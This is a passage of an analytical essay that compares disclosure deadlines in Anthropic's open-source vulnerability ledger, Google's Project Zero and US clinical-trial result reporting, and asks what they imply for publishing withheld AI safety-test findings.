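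The extra 30 days could be a sensible exception, because publishing a serious flaw that has no patch puts users at risk and many of the maintainers are volunteers. However, Anthropic granted the extension to all the overdue flaws at once, after their deadlines had passed, and gave no reason for any individual flaw. In the same announcement, Anthropic argues that a flaw can no longer be expected to stay private for 90 days. If so, attackers may already know about some of the overdue flaws, while people who use the affected software have had no warning.

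Overload explains much of the delay in finding, checking and fixing flaws. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Garrity had estimated in June that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace then. Maintainers are struggling too. KIberblick reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, now accept reports of low and medium severity only in public because of the "avalanche" they receive.

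But publishing a report that Anthropic has already written and sent takes far less work than checking a new one, so overload is a weak excuse for leaving the ledger untouched for more than three months.

Most likely, maintainers couldn't keep up and Anthropic chose to miss its deadline rather than expose their users. That was a defensible choice, but Anthropic should have announced it when the deadlines passed. For months, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had extended the deadlines on purpose or neglected the ledger. A second blanket extension in December would make the deadline look much like a patent secrecy order, which agencies renew almost automatically.

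### A legal deadline for clinical trials

Clinical trials are the closest test of whether a legal deadline stops organisations from hiding their findings. The *sponsor*, the organisation that starts and controls a trial, often sells the product being tested and may lose money if the results are bad.

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of certain trials to submit their results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US register, within a year of the date the last participant is examined for the trial's main outcome. People disagreed for years about which trials the law covered, and detailed rules settling this took effect only in 2017. The first results under those rules were due in January 2018.

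A sponsor can get a certificate that delays its deadline for a limited time if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hasn't yet approved the product or the new use under study. Certificates are also available in exceptional circumstances. A sponsor that misses its deadline without a certificate risks a fine, which by 2019 could reach $12,103 a day, or about $4.4 million for a trial one year overdue.

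In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked every trial that was publicly identifiable as due to report results. They downloaded the whole register on 16 September 2019 and left out 666 trials that had a certificate of delay.

| Results submitted | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year, as the law requires | 1,722 | 40.9% |
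| Late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not by September 2019 | 1,523 | 36.2% |
| Total due | 4,209 | 100% |

The deadline seemed to affect behaviour, as submissions rose sharply when the due date approached, particularly from companies. It took 424 days for half the trials to report, about two months past the deadline. The share that reported on time stopped improving in July 2018. Companies were more likely than universities and other non-government sponsors to report on time, but once a company's trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time.

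These figures don't show how much the law achieved. An earlier study found that only 13.4% of trials had reported within a year, but its looser definition included trials the law didn't cover, so the two percentages aren't comparable. DeVito and colleagues counted only results on the register, and some of the missing ones may have appeared in journals, though earlier research found that the register is often the only place a trial's results appear.

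### Fines that nobody imposed

DeVito and colleagues found no public record of the FDA enforcing any part of the 2017 rules. They estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. An FDA official told them in May 2018 that the agency wanted "voluntary compliance" and was concentrating on higher-risk trials and repeat offenders.

The FDA issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron, which faced fines if it didn't submit the missing results within 30 days. The 2019 count came before this notice, so it is evidence about a deadline without visible enforcement. Compliance may have changed a good deal since 2019, so the count isn't evidence about how the law works today.

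Under those conditions, more than a third of due results were missing from the register despite the deadline. Outsiders could still identify the overdue results, which they could not do under a voluntary promise with no date. DeVito and colleagues set up a website, updated daily, that names every overdue trial and its sponsor.

### What made deadlines hold

| | Project Zero | Anthropic's ledger | US clinical trials, to 2019 |
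|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | The team that found the flaw | Anthropic, which found the flaw | The sponsor, whose product may look bad |
| Can outsiders see a lapse? | Yes, since 2025 | Partly | Yes, for most trials |
| What happens if nobody fixes or reports anything | The flaw becomes public | The flaw stays secret until Anthropic decides to publish | The results stay secret, and the sponsor risks a fine |
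| Workload | 107 reports on the 2026 register | 5,087 reports in about a year | Usually a few trials per sponsor, though some have dozens |
| Record | Ten extensions in 2,103 cases | An undisclosed number of serious flaws overdue | 41% on time, 64% eventually |

These cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters, but they do show that findings can be published late even when the person deciding isn't embarrassed by them. Anthropic's ledger lists flaws in other people's software, and publishing them advertises how capable its models are, yet Anthropic still published late.

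Making lapses visible wasn't enough either. Anyone could look up which clinical trials were overdue, but compliance stayed flat for more than a year. Anthropic admitted its lapse after Garrity had repeatedly reviewed the ledger in public, so visibility may have helped in that case. However, there is no evidence that his reviews prompted the admission.

The cases differ most in what happens when the responsible party does nothing. A software vendor that ignores Project Zero's report gets the publicity it wanted to avoid, without any action by a court or regulator. A trial sponsor that does nothing keeps its results secret unless the FDA acts. Fines might have changed this, but sponsors had little reason to fear them before 2019. Anthropic faced no formal penalty.

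Workload probably matters too. Project Zero sends few enough reports to follow each one. Among trial sponsors, the quarter with the most registered trials had about 17 times the odds of reporting results as the quarter with the fewest, after adjusting for other differences. Large sponsors have more results to submit, but they are also more likely to have staff whose job is to submit them. An evaluator that withholds findings should make someone responsible for the release dates and avoid promising dates for more findings than that person can check.

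KIberblick says its own project used AI to find 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, far fewer than Anthropic found. It says it checked each flaw before reporting it and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick is promoting its own work, and the flaws it found may have been easier to fix, but maintainers plausibly respond better to a few well-checked reports than to thousands.

### How closely each case resembles AI testing

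Project Zero most resembles an evaluator testing a model that anyone can download, since neither needs the maker's permission to test or publish. Its record therefore shows what a deadline can achieve for an independent tester, and it would be a mistake to expect the same for a tester who needs the developer's consent.

Anthropic's ledger resembles a developer's voluntary promise to publish its own withheld findings. A developer reporting on its own model might miss more deadlines, because it would have more to lose from publication than Anthropic has from revealing flaws in other people's software. But it would often have a weaker excuse for missing them, since the conclusion of an AI test usually can't help attackers immediately the way a full report of an unpatched software flaw can.

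The clinical-trial law is the closest match for a developer testing its own model, because the trial's sponsor also controls the data, knows the result first and may profit from silence. But the register usually shows that a trial took place, so DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results. Developers don't have to register most of their safety tests, so outsiders couldn't calculate the same percentage for AI.

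AI developers could also argue for delay on the grounds that publishing some findings might help someone build a weapon, which drug trial sponsors can rarely claim. Certificates of delay covered about one in seven of the trials whose results would otherwise have been due by September 2019. If AI developers could get similar certificates by citing misuse, they would probably seek them for a much larger share of their worst results, and a regulator would have to judge each claim without the public seeing the evidence.

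A law for AI would be easier to police in one respect, because only a dozen or so companies build the most advanced models and a regulator could follow each of them individually. The American rules required results from thousands of trials. The AI companies also have the staff to meet a deadline, as the largest trial sponsors do. Whether they met it would depend on whether the regulator was willing to penalize them and whether an outside evaluator had its own copy of the results and the right to publish them.
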